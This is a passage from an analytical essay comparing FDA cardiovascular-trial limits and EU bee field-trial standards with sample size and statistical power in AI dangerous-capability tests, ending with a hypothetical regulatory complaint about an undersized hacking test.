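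A small trial gives a wide interval, which hurts the company under this rule. Wide intervals had helped Bendectin's maker in court because the families had the burden of proof.

The FDA also warned that meeting the limit might not be enough. For example, a best estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper end was below 1.8. The interval would then start at about 1.25, so the increase in risk would be statistically significant.

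The guidance gives no derivation for 1.8 or 1.3. It was also not legally binding, since the FDA called its contents recommendations and allowed companies to propose alternatives.

### From a limit to a number of heart events

Once a regulator has chosen a limit, the size of the study follows from it. If two groups are equal in size and have E heart events between them, the logarithm of the relative risk has a standard error of about 2/√E. The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. If the drug has no effect, the estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero in 90% of trials. To exclude a relative risk of R with 90% power, the trial therefore needs ln R to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

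E = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)².

The result is about 122 events for R = 1.8 and 611 for R = 1.3. The FDA's Lisa Yanoff gives these figures in a 2018 slide presentation, *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance and Overview of the Guidance Recommendations*, along with the patient time needed if 3% of patients have an event each year.

| Relative risk to exclude | Heart events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest estimate that still passes |
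|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

Within the advisory committee's preferred range, lowering the limit from 1.4 to 1.2 raises the number of events a trial needs from about 370 to about 1,260. At an event rate of 3% a year, a relative risk of 1.3 means nine extra events per 1,000 patients each year, so the FDA accepted that a drug could pass while doing some harm.

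The 90% power applies only to a drug with no effect on the heart. A drug that truly raised the risk by 10% would pass the 1.3 limit in about 54% of trials with 611 events. A drug that raised it by 30% would pass the looser 1.8 limit in about 44% of trials with 122 events. This is why the FDA wanted a second, larger trial. A drug whose true risk was exactly at either limit would pass that limit 2.5% of the time, half the 5% allowed by the one-sided bound on AI tests.

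### Alogliptin

The Japanese company Takeda applied for approval of alogliptin in December 2007, a year before the guidance existed. In March 2009 the FDA told the company that it had too little clinical data to meet the guidance's statistical requirements. On June 26 the FDA declined to approve the drug and asked for another cardiovascular trial, according to Takeda (2009).

White, Cannon and colleagues (2013), in *Alogliptin after Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, report no imbalance in cardiovascular events among about 6,000 patients in the early alogliptin trials, 4,168 of whom took the drug. A pooled comparison with placebo gave a relative risk of 0.63, which would mean fewer events with alogliptin. But the confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 1.91 (Cobble and Frederich, 2012, *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus*), so the comparison did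 not exclude a relative risk of 1.8.

The main late-stage trials had 4,702 patients but recorded only 18 major heart events by the FDA's count. Even if those events had come from two groups of equal size, a harmless drug would have had about a one-in-four chance of meeting the 1.8 limit.

The FDA's decision on alogliptin is the closest precedent for finding an assessment inadequate because it was imprecise. The FDA did not need evidence of harm or proof that Takeda had run its trials badly. A critic of an AI test could cite the case against a developer who argues that nobody can call a test inadequate until someone finds the dangerous capability.

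The precedent has limits. American law requires a drug company to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas the AI laws in Europe, California and New York do not require developers to get approval before a release. The FDA also withheld permission instead of punishing Takeda for its past trials, so a court that fined a developer for a small test would be going further than the FDA did.

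Takeda also had a reasonable complaint about timing, because it had finished its application before the FDA announced the limits. The trade publication BioWorld called the company's trials "nearly bullet-proof" and wrote that the new policy appeared to have derailed the drug. A developer could make the same complaint if a regulator applied a new sample-size standard to an old test. The complaint would be weaker if the developer had claimed that the old test excluded a particular risk, since it could always have calculated the upper bound.

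### The EXAMINE trial

Takeda's new trial, EXAMINE, enrolled 5,380 patients at 898 centers in 49 countries. All had been hospitalized for a heart attack or unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack) 15 to 90 days earlier. Half received alogliptin and half a placebo, on top of their usual treatment, and researchers followed all the patients for a median of 18 months.

The trial had only slightly more patients than the earlier ones but recorded 621 heart events, compared with 18, because its patients were much more likely to have one. A dangerous capability test likewise needs conditions in which the capability would appear if the model had it. More attempts under weak elicitation add little evidence, just as more healthy young patients would add little to a heart trial.

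The researchers decided in advance to compare the results with the 1.8 limit after 80, 100, 125 and 150 events, and to stop the trial if all four analyses failed to exclude it. If one succeeded, they would continue the trial and test the 1.3 limit after 550 and then 650 events. Repeated analyses give a harmful drug more chances to pass by luck, so each used a stricter confidence level than a single analysis would have needed.

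The first analysis, after 83 events, gave an upper bound of 1.51. The trial passed with fewer than 122 events because the estimate happened to be favorable, at 0.81. By the end of the trial, events had occurred in 305 patients on alogliptin (11.3%) and 316 on placebo (11.8%). The hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for when events happen, was 0.96, with an upper bound of 1.16.

The FDA rejected alogliptin a second time in April 2012, then approved it in January 2013. The approval letter, in the FDA's *Approval Package* (2013), said the available data had "not definitively excluded" a serious cardiovascular risk. It required Takeda to complete a trial that excluded a relative risk of 1.3, which made the guidance's recommendation binding for this drug.

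EXAMINE showed that alogliptin met the FDA's standard, but it did not show that the FDA was wrong to refuse the drug in 2009. Eighteen events were too few to distinguish a harmless drug from one that raised the risk by 80%.

### What the large trials found

A small number of events can be misleading, as it was for saxagliptin, a similar drug from another company. Its early trials recorded about 40 events and gave a hazard ratio of 0.43, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.80, so it easily met the 1.8 limit. Cobble and Frederich, one of whom worked for a company that made saxagliptin, wrote that the drug might reduce cardiovascular risk. The later SAVOR trial, which recorded 1,222 events, did not find this benefit. Its hazard ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12.

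By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, in more than 72,000 patients. None of the trials showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and four showed a statistically significant reduction. The FDA then approved some of these drugs for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

The large trials also revealed harms that the smaller ones had missed. In SAVOR, 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.27. Trials of other drugs found more damage to the retina and more amputations. These were secondary findings among many comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

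In EXAMINE, the hazard ratio for heart failure was 1.19, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.58. This was not statistically significant, but it was compatible with the increase in SAVOR. A trial large enough to exclude one risk can be too small to exclude another, so a developer cannot rely on one well-powered hacking test to exclude the risk of every kind of cyberattack.

### Costs and the end of the fixed limits

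The demand for heart data was a heavy burden. Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt (2016), in *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes*, counted 17 completed or ongoing trials with more than 140,000 participants. Alogliptin reached the American market more than five years after Takeda applied for approval, and the demand caused at least part of that delay.

None of the eight drugs tested under the rule was found to be harmful, so critics could fairly ask whether the rule was worth this cost. But eight drugs are a small sample. If they were independent and representative, the formula for zero successes would exclude only a rate of harmful drugs above 31%. Companies may also have abandoned risky drugs early because they expected them to fail, in which case the rule had a benefit that the completed trials do not show.

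In March 2020 the FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which sets no fixed limit on relative risk. The recommended minimums for testing a new drug include 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials and 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. Advisers had told the agency to base trials after approval on warning signs in the earlier data instead of a "one-size-fits-all approach". If there is a specific concern, the FDA can still ask a company to collect enough events to exclude a particular risk.

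As of May 2026, the agency's web page still marked *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* as a draft. The old limits are gone, but their replacement is not final.

The new approach is cheaper and covers more kinds of harm, but it no longer guarantees a particular precision. 4,000 patient-years would produce about 120 heart events among people taking the drug if the event rate were 3% a year, but only 25 at the rate in saxagliptin's early trials, about 6 per 1,000 patient-years. A rule for AI tests that required a fixed number of attempts without specifying a success rate to exclude would have the same weakness.

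The FDA changed course after a decade of large trials. No comparable record exists for dangerous capabilities, which weakens any argument developers could make from the FDA's decision against a fixed standard for AI tests. New models also arrive every few months with greater abilities, so reassuring results for old models provide little evidence about the next one.

### What AI tests lack

The FDA's rule worked because the harm could be counted, each trial had a comparison group, and the agency had set the limit. A committee decided which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths without knowing which treatment each patient had received. AI tests meet these conditions to different degrees.

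| Test | Countable outcome | Comparison group | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | Yes | Not needed for a limit on the success rate | Usually missing |
| Randomized uplift trial | Yes, on a substitute task | Yes | No common limit, though Anthropic set its own in 2025 |
| Expert ratings | Opinions about the model's help | Usually missing | Usually missing |
| Time-horizon estimate | Yes, tasks passed or failed | Not needed for a limit in hours | Only if a policy names the hours and the tasks |

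Hacking tests come closest to the diabetes drug trials. Developers can easily count successes and repeat attempts, so these tests mainly lack a success rate that they must exclude. Time-horizon tests would need more long tasks as well as a limit in hours.

Uplift trials have a comparison group, but they would have to be much larger. By the FDA's formula, a trial of a model that gives no help needs about 40 successes to have a 90% chance of excluding Anthropic's 2025 mark of 2.8 times. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had nine successes among 153 people, and at that rate 40 successes would take close to 700 participants. The trial did exclude 2.8, but only because the group with AI happened to do slightly worse. If the two groups had done equally well, the interval would have reached about 3.3.

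AI tests also measure harm less directly than drug trials do. A heart attack in a trial is the harm itself, but a successful attack on a simulated network is only evidence of what a model might do elsewhere. A limit on the success rate would therefore need to come with rules on how testers elicit a model's capabilities and how closely the test resembles the real danger.

A regulator could set the success rate that hacking tests must exclude, although developers may argue that nobody knows the right figure. The FDA's advisers did not agree on one figure for diabetes drugs, and the agency still chose limits of 1.8 and 1.3, without publishing a derivation in its guidance. The limit for hacking tests could be looser for release to a few vetted users and stricter for general release. Fourteen attempts with no successes would exclude a 20% success rate at 95% confidence, and 59 would exclude 5%.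 Until a regulator sets such a limit, a critic has to find one in the developer's own policy or persuade a court to accept one after the test is over.

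## Pesticide field trials and the harm to bees they could detect

European regulators have also tried to specify how much harm a study must be able to detect. In 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the EU, proposed that no pesticide should shrink a honeybee colony by more than 7%, and that field trials should be large enough to detect a loss of that size. Manufacturers replied that nobody could run trials that large.

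The dispute was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds and that spread through the plant as it grows. Bees can be exposed to them through dust from sowing, pollen and nectar, and droplets on young plants. In May 2013 the European Commission banned most uses of three neonicotinoids on about 100 crops, including maize and oilseed rape. Bayer sold two of the three and Syngenta sold the other. Both companies sued, and Syngenta asked for €367.9 million in damages.

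### The evidence before the restrictions

Three studies in early 2012 reported effects on bees from pesticide doses that did not kill them outright. According to the General Court's *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), one team tracked honeybees with radio tags and found that many bees exposed to Syngenta's product failed to return to the hive. Another found that bumblebee colonies exposed to a Bayer product grew more slowly and produced fewer queens. EFSA cautioned that most of the doses were probably higher than bees would encounter in the field.

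In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to bees from several pesticide uses, based mostly on laboratory tests. It had too little data to say whether the products threatened the long-term survival of colonies. The companies answered that field trials and years of monitoring had shown no harm to colonies.

In March 2013, a British government agency published a field study of bumblebee colonies near treated crops. EFSA's *The FERA study on bumble bees* (2013) reports that the agency's researchers concluded the study did not show conclusively that normal pesticide use had a major effect. That conclusion would be accurate whether the pesticide did no harm, a little harm, or a lot of harm that the study was too small to confirm.

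### Fields, hives and the 7% limit

The older field trial standard from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organisation (EPPO) recommended at least four colonies per treatment and called replication, the use of several separate fields, "often not feasible". If colony size has a standard deviation of 20% of the average, a trial with four treated and four untreated colonies has 80% power only if the pesticide shrinks colonies by about 48% or more.

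Adding hives beside the same field does not make up for having too few fields. Those hives share the same weather, food and diseases, so a difference between one treated and one untreated field may have nothing to do with the pesticide. *Neonicotinoids and bee health* (Campbell, 2013), a critique of EFSA's proposals, makes this point and concludes that the true unit of replication is the field. Similarly, in METR's tests, more attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks.

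EFSA's *Guidance Document on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2013) appeared in July, after the restrictions. According to the trade publication Food Safety, it allows honeybee colonies to shrink by no more than 7% at any time. To detect a 7% loss, a trial would need about 28 fields, spaced 4 km apart so that bees from untreated fields would not feed on treated ones.

If the variation between fields stays the same, the number of fields needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss to be detected, so halving the limit quadruples the number of fields. The table applies this rule to the 28-field estimate and allows 16 km² per field.

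| Loss to detect | Who used this figure | Fields needed | Land needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | The Commission in court, citing a 2012 EFSA opinion | 112 | 1,792 km² |
| 7% | EFSA's 2013 guidance | 28 | 448 km² |
| 10% | EU agriculture ministers in 2021 | 14 | 224 km² |
| 20% | A study by Syngenta employees | 4 | 64 km² |

The rule is unreliable for very small trials, so the figure in the last row is somewhat too low. The percentages also come from different arguments. The Commission used 3.5% as the point at which losses stop being negligible, while Syngenta's study put the threshold for any effect on a colony at more than 20%. But the table shows why the parties could disagree about whether the same trial was large enough.

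### The objection that an adequate trial is impracticable

The European Crop Protection Association, the manufacturers' trade body, said that one trial would need 448 km², an area larger than Malta. It added in *Bee Guidance Document and Practical Approach* (2017) that Europe did not have enough testing capacity and that laboratories could test honeybee larvae only from May to August. *Summary report Workshop GD Bees* (2014), the record of a Commission workshop, lists national authorities' concerns about whether the required studies were feasible and about the lack of agreed test methods.

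The companies' complaint about the standard was reasonable, but it also weakened their own evidence. If a trial needs 28 fields to detect a 7% loss, earlier trials with only a few fields could not have ruled out such a loss either. Those trials might still have ruled out a loss of 20%. A company could therefore defend them only by arguing that colonies can tolerate losses well above 7%, and the cost of research is not evidence for that.

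There was little independent evidence for the 7% limit. Woodcock, Heard and colleagues (2016), in *Replication effect sizes and identifying the biological impacts of pesticides on bees*, analyzed the statistical power that the limit required. They objected that EFSA had based the limit solely on expert judgment, and proposed deriving it from experiments or simulations of how smaller colonies affect a bee population. *Design and analysis of field studies with bees*, a critique of a draft of the guidance, also found no convincing scientific argument for EFSA's limits.

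This was the most useful form of the objection because a regulator can respond by finding a better limit. A developer who considers an AI test impracticable could likewise argue openly for a higher threshold. Keeping the strict threshold but running a test too small to exclude it misleads the public about what the developer has ruled out.

### The revised limit

Most EU countries never fully endorsed the 2013 guidance, according to Fera's *Changes to EFSA's guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products*. In 2019 the Commission and the member states asked EFSA to revise it. EFSA's *Review of the Guidance Document for the risk assessment for bees* (2020) offered them several ways to choose a new limit, including one based on the long-term survival of colonies and one on how much their size varies naturally.

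To measure natural variation, EFSA simulated pesticide-free colonies 500 times in each of 19 European environments (*Analysis of background variability of honey bee colony size*, 2021). In June 2021 the EU's agriculture ministers settled on 10% for honeybees, and EFSA used that figure in its revised guidance of May 2023. The ministers set no number for bumblebees or solitary bees because there was too little data.

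By the scaling rule, raising the detectable effect from 7% to 10% halves the number of fields needed. One trial had already come close to that precision. *Neonicotinoid Field Trial Experimental Design* (2017) calculated that 11 replicate blocks could detect effects of 10% to 20% on many, but not all, measures of honeybee colonies. The trial's designers did this calculation before they had results, so they could not have chosen the detectable effect to suit the outcome.

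A limit of 10% does not settle whether a trial must find a statistically significant loss or rule out a loss of 10%. A trial with 80% power to detect a 10% loss in a two-sided test has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The observed loss must be at least 7% to be statistically significant, but below about 4.1% to exclude a 10% loss at 95% confidence with a one-sided bound.

An observed loss of 5% is therefore neither significant nor low enough to rule out a 10% loss, which is the limit. If regulators accept any result that is not significant, a pesticide that causes a 10% loss passes 20% of the time. If they require the company to rule out a 10% loss, that pesticide passes 5% of the time, but a harmless one fails about 12% of the time. The companies' objection about cost is stronger under the second rule, because a small trial would keep harmless products off the market.

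### What the companies argued in court

Bayer and Syngenta argued in court that EFSA should have used EPPO's existing guidance instead of its own 2012 opinion, which described weaknesses in that guidance but did not replace it. Because EFSA's new guidance was unfinished, the companies could not know which studies would satisfy the agency, and the timetable was too short for new field trials. Gaps in the data were therefore inevitable, whatever the real risk. Syngenta said that regulators should fix the "rules of the game" in advance. Neither company asked the courts to decide how many fields a trial needs.

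The General Court accepted much of this account of the facts. It acknowledged that a longer assessment would probably have been more accurate, and that EFSA's findings might include "false alarms" that later field trials would have ruled out. But it held that the Commission did not have to wait for the guidance to be finished and the trials run, which would have taken at least two and a half years.

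The companies also complained that EFSA had ignored field studies that found no harm. Of the several that the court examined, one did not test Syngenta's product, one was completed only after EFSA's report, and one omitted essential details of its methods. The court accepted EFSA's reasons for setting these studies aside, and none of those reasons was a calculation of statistical power.

Bayer argued that years of monitoring had found no correlation between neonicotinoids and colony losses, so the products did not cause them. The court disagreed. Monitoring programs usually have no unexposed control group and do not control the dose, so they can reveal a risk but cannot demonstrate its absence. A field trial with a control group can provide stronger evidence. A developer who cites the lack of reported catastrophes since a model's release is also relying on monitoring, and could expect the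 same objection.

### What the courts decided

The General Court rejected Bayer's and Syngenta's claims in May 2018. Only Bayer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). Neither court ruled on statistical power or decided whether any trial had enough fields or colonies.

The courts relied on the precautionary principle, a general principle of EU law that lets authorities act against a risk before anyone has fully proved it. The General Court held that the principle can justify restrictions when studies are unable to settle the matter because of the "insufficiency, inconclusiveness or imprecision" of their results, provided real harm remains likely if the risk materializes. This wording comes closest to covering underpowered trials, because their results are imprecise.

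The principle does not allow a restriction based on a "purely hypothetical" risk, so the authority needs adequate scientific support for its concern. EFSA had such support. For example, it considered four field studies of the droplets on young maize plants, and the deaths in three of them indicated an acute risk to bees. It admitted that four studies were few and that further research should confirm the finding. Deaths in a few studies could thus justify concern, although an absence of deaths in so few studies would not have established safety.

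A company that wants approval for a pesticide must prove that the pesticide meets the safety criteria. When the Commission reviews an existing approval, it must show that the pesticide no longer meets them, but solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt is enough. The Court of Justice held that the burden of proof then returns to the company, and that the company has no right to run new studies to fill gaps in the evidence before the Commission acts.

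Bayer complained that, under the General Court's reasoning, stricter criteria alone could end an approval by making old studies insufficient. The Court of Justice answered that the Commission also needs new data that invalidate the earlier conclusion. Proof that an old trial was too small may therefore not justify withdrawing an approval without some positive evidence of risk.

The courts also gave the Commission wide discretion over complex technical questions. To overturn its assessment of the facts, a company had to produce evidence that made the assessment "implausible". When the parties disagreed over whether the right limit was 3.5%, 7% or 20%, the General Court held that the Commission could act while the threshold was still uncertain, and it did not choose between the three figures.

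The General Court checked some of the Commission's evidence closely. It rejected the evidence for one route by which sprayed pesticide might reach pollen, because that evidence consisted of a single study of a different neonicotinoid. The ban on spraying survived because the Commission had a better argument about another route, through the soil. Bayer therefore overstated the matter when it complained that the final judgment gave the Commission "almost carte blanche", as reported in Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021).

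The General Court was equally strict with Bayer's figures. Bayer said that about 80% of survey respondents usually read pesticide labels, but the copy of the survey it gave the court showed 66%. The court gave little weight to a second survey because Bayer's excerpt did not show who had conducted it or whether the sample was representative. European judges who can make these checks could also follow the calculation of an upper bound.

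### What carries over to the AI Act

The precautionary principle applies beyond pesticides, but it only guides authorities in using powers they already have. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The neonicotinoid judgments would help the Commission defend such an order while the model's capability was still uncertain. It would need evidence beyond a small test, such as signs that the model was making progress on dangerous tasks.

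To fine an AI provider, the Commission would have to prove at least a negligent infringement. AI models need no approval, so the provider does not start with the burden of proof that a pesticide company has. In competition cases, EU courts give a company the benefit of any doubt about whether it broke the law, and an AI provider would ask for the same treatment. Reasonable doubt about a model's safety could support a restriction, but it would not prove that the provider had broken its duty to test.

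However, a critic of a small test needs to rely less on precaution, because the upper bound shows for certain what the test could not exclude. The legal dispute would then be over whether the Act required a better test, and a provider outside the Code of Practice would have to show that its own method was adequate.

The Commission might expect the courts to defer to it on technical questions, such as whether a test reflected the state of the art. It could expect less deference on the fine, since the Court of Justice can cancel or change it. Legal certainty would also count for more, because the General Court said that rules with financial consequences must be especially clear and predictable. The General Court let EFSA judge old pesticide data by newer science because the review was about whether farmers could keep using the products. A provider facing a fine could fairly object if the Commission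 applied a minimum number of attempts that nobody had announced when the provider ran the test.

The objection that larger tests are impractical is weak for most hacking tests, which are cheap to repeat, but much stronger for uplift trials and time-horizon estimates. In those two cases, the developer has a good answer to the charge that it was negligent not to run a larger test. But it still has no basis for claiming that the smaller test excluded the risk, just as the pesticide companies could not give their trials on a few fields the statistical power of a 28-field trial by showing that 28 fields were too expensive.

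## A model complaint and the developer's defence

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into company networks. The developer builds 8 tasks and runs the model 5 times on each, and the model fails all 40 attempts. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at tasks of this kind, and it reports that the model did not reach this threshold. Nobody has since shown that the report was wrong. A regulator now alleges that the developer had no adequate basis for it.

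If the 40 attempts are independent, this is a close case. The test had 87% power to detect a 5% success rate, but the upper bound is 7.2%, so the result does not exclude the threshold at 95% confidence. The regulator's case is much stronger if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

### Eight tasks or forty attempts

A task that is too hard for a model on the first attempt is usually still too hard on the fifth. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, r, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task always end the same way. With m attempts per task, correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the design effect. For five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 40 attempts carry about as much information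 as 13 independent ones. The formula for zero successes then gives an upper bound of about 20% on the success rate.

That figure is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against it because the design effect is an approximation for variances, while the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate and these rates vary around an average, p. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five attempts at one task fail is

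(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5).

The chance that all eight tasks produce only failures is this product raised to the eighth power. That chance is 5% when p is about 16%, so 16% is the better estimate of the upper bound.

| Correlation within a task | Effective attempts | Rough upper bound | Beta-binomial upper bound | Chance that a model at 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 13% |
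| 0.1 | 29 | 10% | 8.7% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 20% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% | 31% | 66% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test's power against a 5% rate falls from 87% to 60%.

The regulator cannot estimate the correlation from this test, because all 40 attempts failed and the results therefore don't vary. It needs results from another model that sometimes succeeds at the same or similar tasks. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours imply a correlation of roughly 0.7. So 0.5 is plausible, but GPT-5 succeeded in about half its attempts at those tasks, and the correlation may be different for a model that rarely succeeds.

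The developer also has a good reply if its threshold covers only these eight tasks. The 7.2% bound then holds for the average success rate on them, even if some are much harder than others, because for a given average, unequal success rates make 40 straight failures less likely. The regulator's correlation argument works only if the developer made a claim about network attacks in general. In this example it did, since its policy refers to "tasks of this kind".

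Readers may not be able to tell which unit a developer counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but readers cannot calculate it because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Similarly, "0 out of 40" could mean 40 tasks attempted once each or 8 tasks attempted five times each.

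Kaur adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. If the developer's model kept notes from one attempt to the next, its five attempts at a task were also closer to one long attempt.

### The allegations

The core of the complaint could read:

1. The developer's policy sets the threshold at a 5% success rate on network attacks of this kind.
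2. The developer's own risk assessment treats a model at that rate as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.
3. The developer made 5 attempts at each of 8 tasks. A model at the threshold would have passed 13% of the time if the attempts were independent, and about 40% of the time if attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5.
4. When the developer planned the test, professional guidance told testers to choose the number of tasks by calculating power and to report uncertainty.
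5. The developer relied on the 40 failures when it reported that the model was below the threshold and released it without the stronger safeguards.

In Europe, the regulator would tie these allegations to the duty to test to the state of the art, and in California to the developer's framework or public statements. The regulator would not be alleging that the model can break into a network.

The regulator has to set the effect size in advance because the test has much more power to detect a larger effect. The same 40 attempts have more than 98% power to detect a 10% success rate if they are independent, and 85% if the correlation is 0.5. A developer who could choose the rate afterward would choose 10%. Kaur's reporting template therefore requires the smallest effect of interest to be "prespecified, not chosen post hoc".

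The regulator's best argument about power assumes that attempts are correlated. The regulator therefore cannot consistently justify the 5% figure by saying that an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time, because that calculation assumes independent attempts. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5, 50 attempts at one randomly chosen task succeed at least once only about 20% of the time, because the AI model will keep failing most tasks that it fails once. The regulator can avoid the contradiction by describing an attacker who tries many different networks, or by relying on the developer's own choice of 5%.

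To prove the third allegation, the regulator needs the results for each task, any earlier models' results on the same tasks, and the original test plan. Drafts of the report and internal messages would help show whether the developer relied on the 40 failures.

### Professional guidance in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated AI tests, on January 30, 2026. Its intended readers include technical staff at AI developers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as covering statistical uncertainty and the need to qualify claims. It also says the draft identifies two sources of variation in a score, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. A developer that treats 40 attempts at eight tasks as 40 separate tasks accounts only for the randomness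 of the answers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave more direct advice on sample size in July, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to use power analysis "where possible" to decide how many items a test needs, and to balance power against cost. It also advises them to run several trials per item and report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

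A regulator could present both documents as evidence of what competent testers do, but neither creates a legal duty, and the developer has several objections. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The network wrote mainly for outside evaluators. It also excluded tests of AI agents from the document's scope, and a model that works its way through a simulated computer network is an agent, although the document says that many of the practices apply to agent tests as well.

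The developer can add that the Princeton researchers themselves used five runs per task in their study of 14 models. But they were measuring how consistently agents behave, not trying to rule out a 5% success rate.

If the developer ran its test in 2025, both documents came too late to show what it should have known. The regulator would then have to rely on the statistical methods, which are much older. Kaur traces the bound for zero successes to a 1983 article in a medical journal. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that calculates confidence intervals, power and the effect of clustered data, and notes that every method in it is decades old.

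One of the package's methods handles correlation by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. If every attempt failed, every resample also contains only failures, so the method wrongly gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The package's exact interval for independent attempts avoids that error but ignores the correlation, so the developer's statistician would have to fit something like the beta-binomial model instead.

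Reporting standards existed before the 2026 guidance. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts, including some from leading AI companies. Developers who follow it state in advance which results would rule a capability in or out, then report how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. The checklist does not cover whether the test itself is good enough.

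The developer might answer that nobody met such standards at the time. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the checklist. All three reports came out before the checklist, and the researchers chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. None fully described its elicitation or stated concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong.

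That is useful evidence for a developer accused of carelessness in early 2025. But practice already varied. Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave none for their versions of it. At least one report fully met eight of the checklist's 23 applicable criteria, so a developer that omitted something its competitors disclosed cannot easily claim that disclosure was impossible. The argument from common practice is weaker still by late 2026, because the network's guidance has been published.

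### Two audits of published tests

Two recent audits suggest that small safety tests are a general problem. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, audited eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items each. If a model gives harmful output for 1% of prompts, seven of the eight suites are large enough to draw out at least one harmful output more than 95% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, none of the suites is large enough. A model with that rate would give no harmful output 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, and 12% of the time on the largest suite.

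The table gives the number of clean trials each claim requires. The figures for 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are Kaur's, and those for 5% come from the same formulas. A shift in the odds compares the stated rate with half that rate.

| Claim | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 2 | 27 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
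| The result shifts the odds by a factor of 10 | 89 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The result shifts the odds by a factor of 100 | 178 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The developer's 40 attempts would support only the weakest of these claims, even if they were independent.

The regulator should cite Kaur for the formulas, not as proof that hacking tests are too small. Most of the audited suites measure whether a model produces harmful output when someone asks for it, so a model that refuses every request shows no harm, however capable it is. One suite instead uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether models refuse too often. Kaur also assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them for particular models.

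Kaur's second finding is more useful for the complaint. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between trials, so a regulator will usually need the developer's internal records to calculate anything better than the independent bound.

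The other audit, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, is about capability itself. It examines when a test justifies concluding that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited tests reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power "at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims".

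A developer can dispute the word "implied", because the result depends on the success rate that the auditors inferred from each policy. A finding about several other tests also does not prove that this developer's test was inadequate. It may even help the developer by showing that respected testers made the same mistake.

#### Testing until the result is clear

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a way to reach the same certainty with fewer attempts. The tester compares the threshold rate, p₀, with a lower, acceptable rate, p₁, and keeps a running total. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) describes Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, in which each failure adds ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] to the total and each success adds a negative amount, ln(p₁/p₀).

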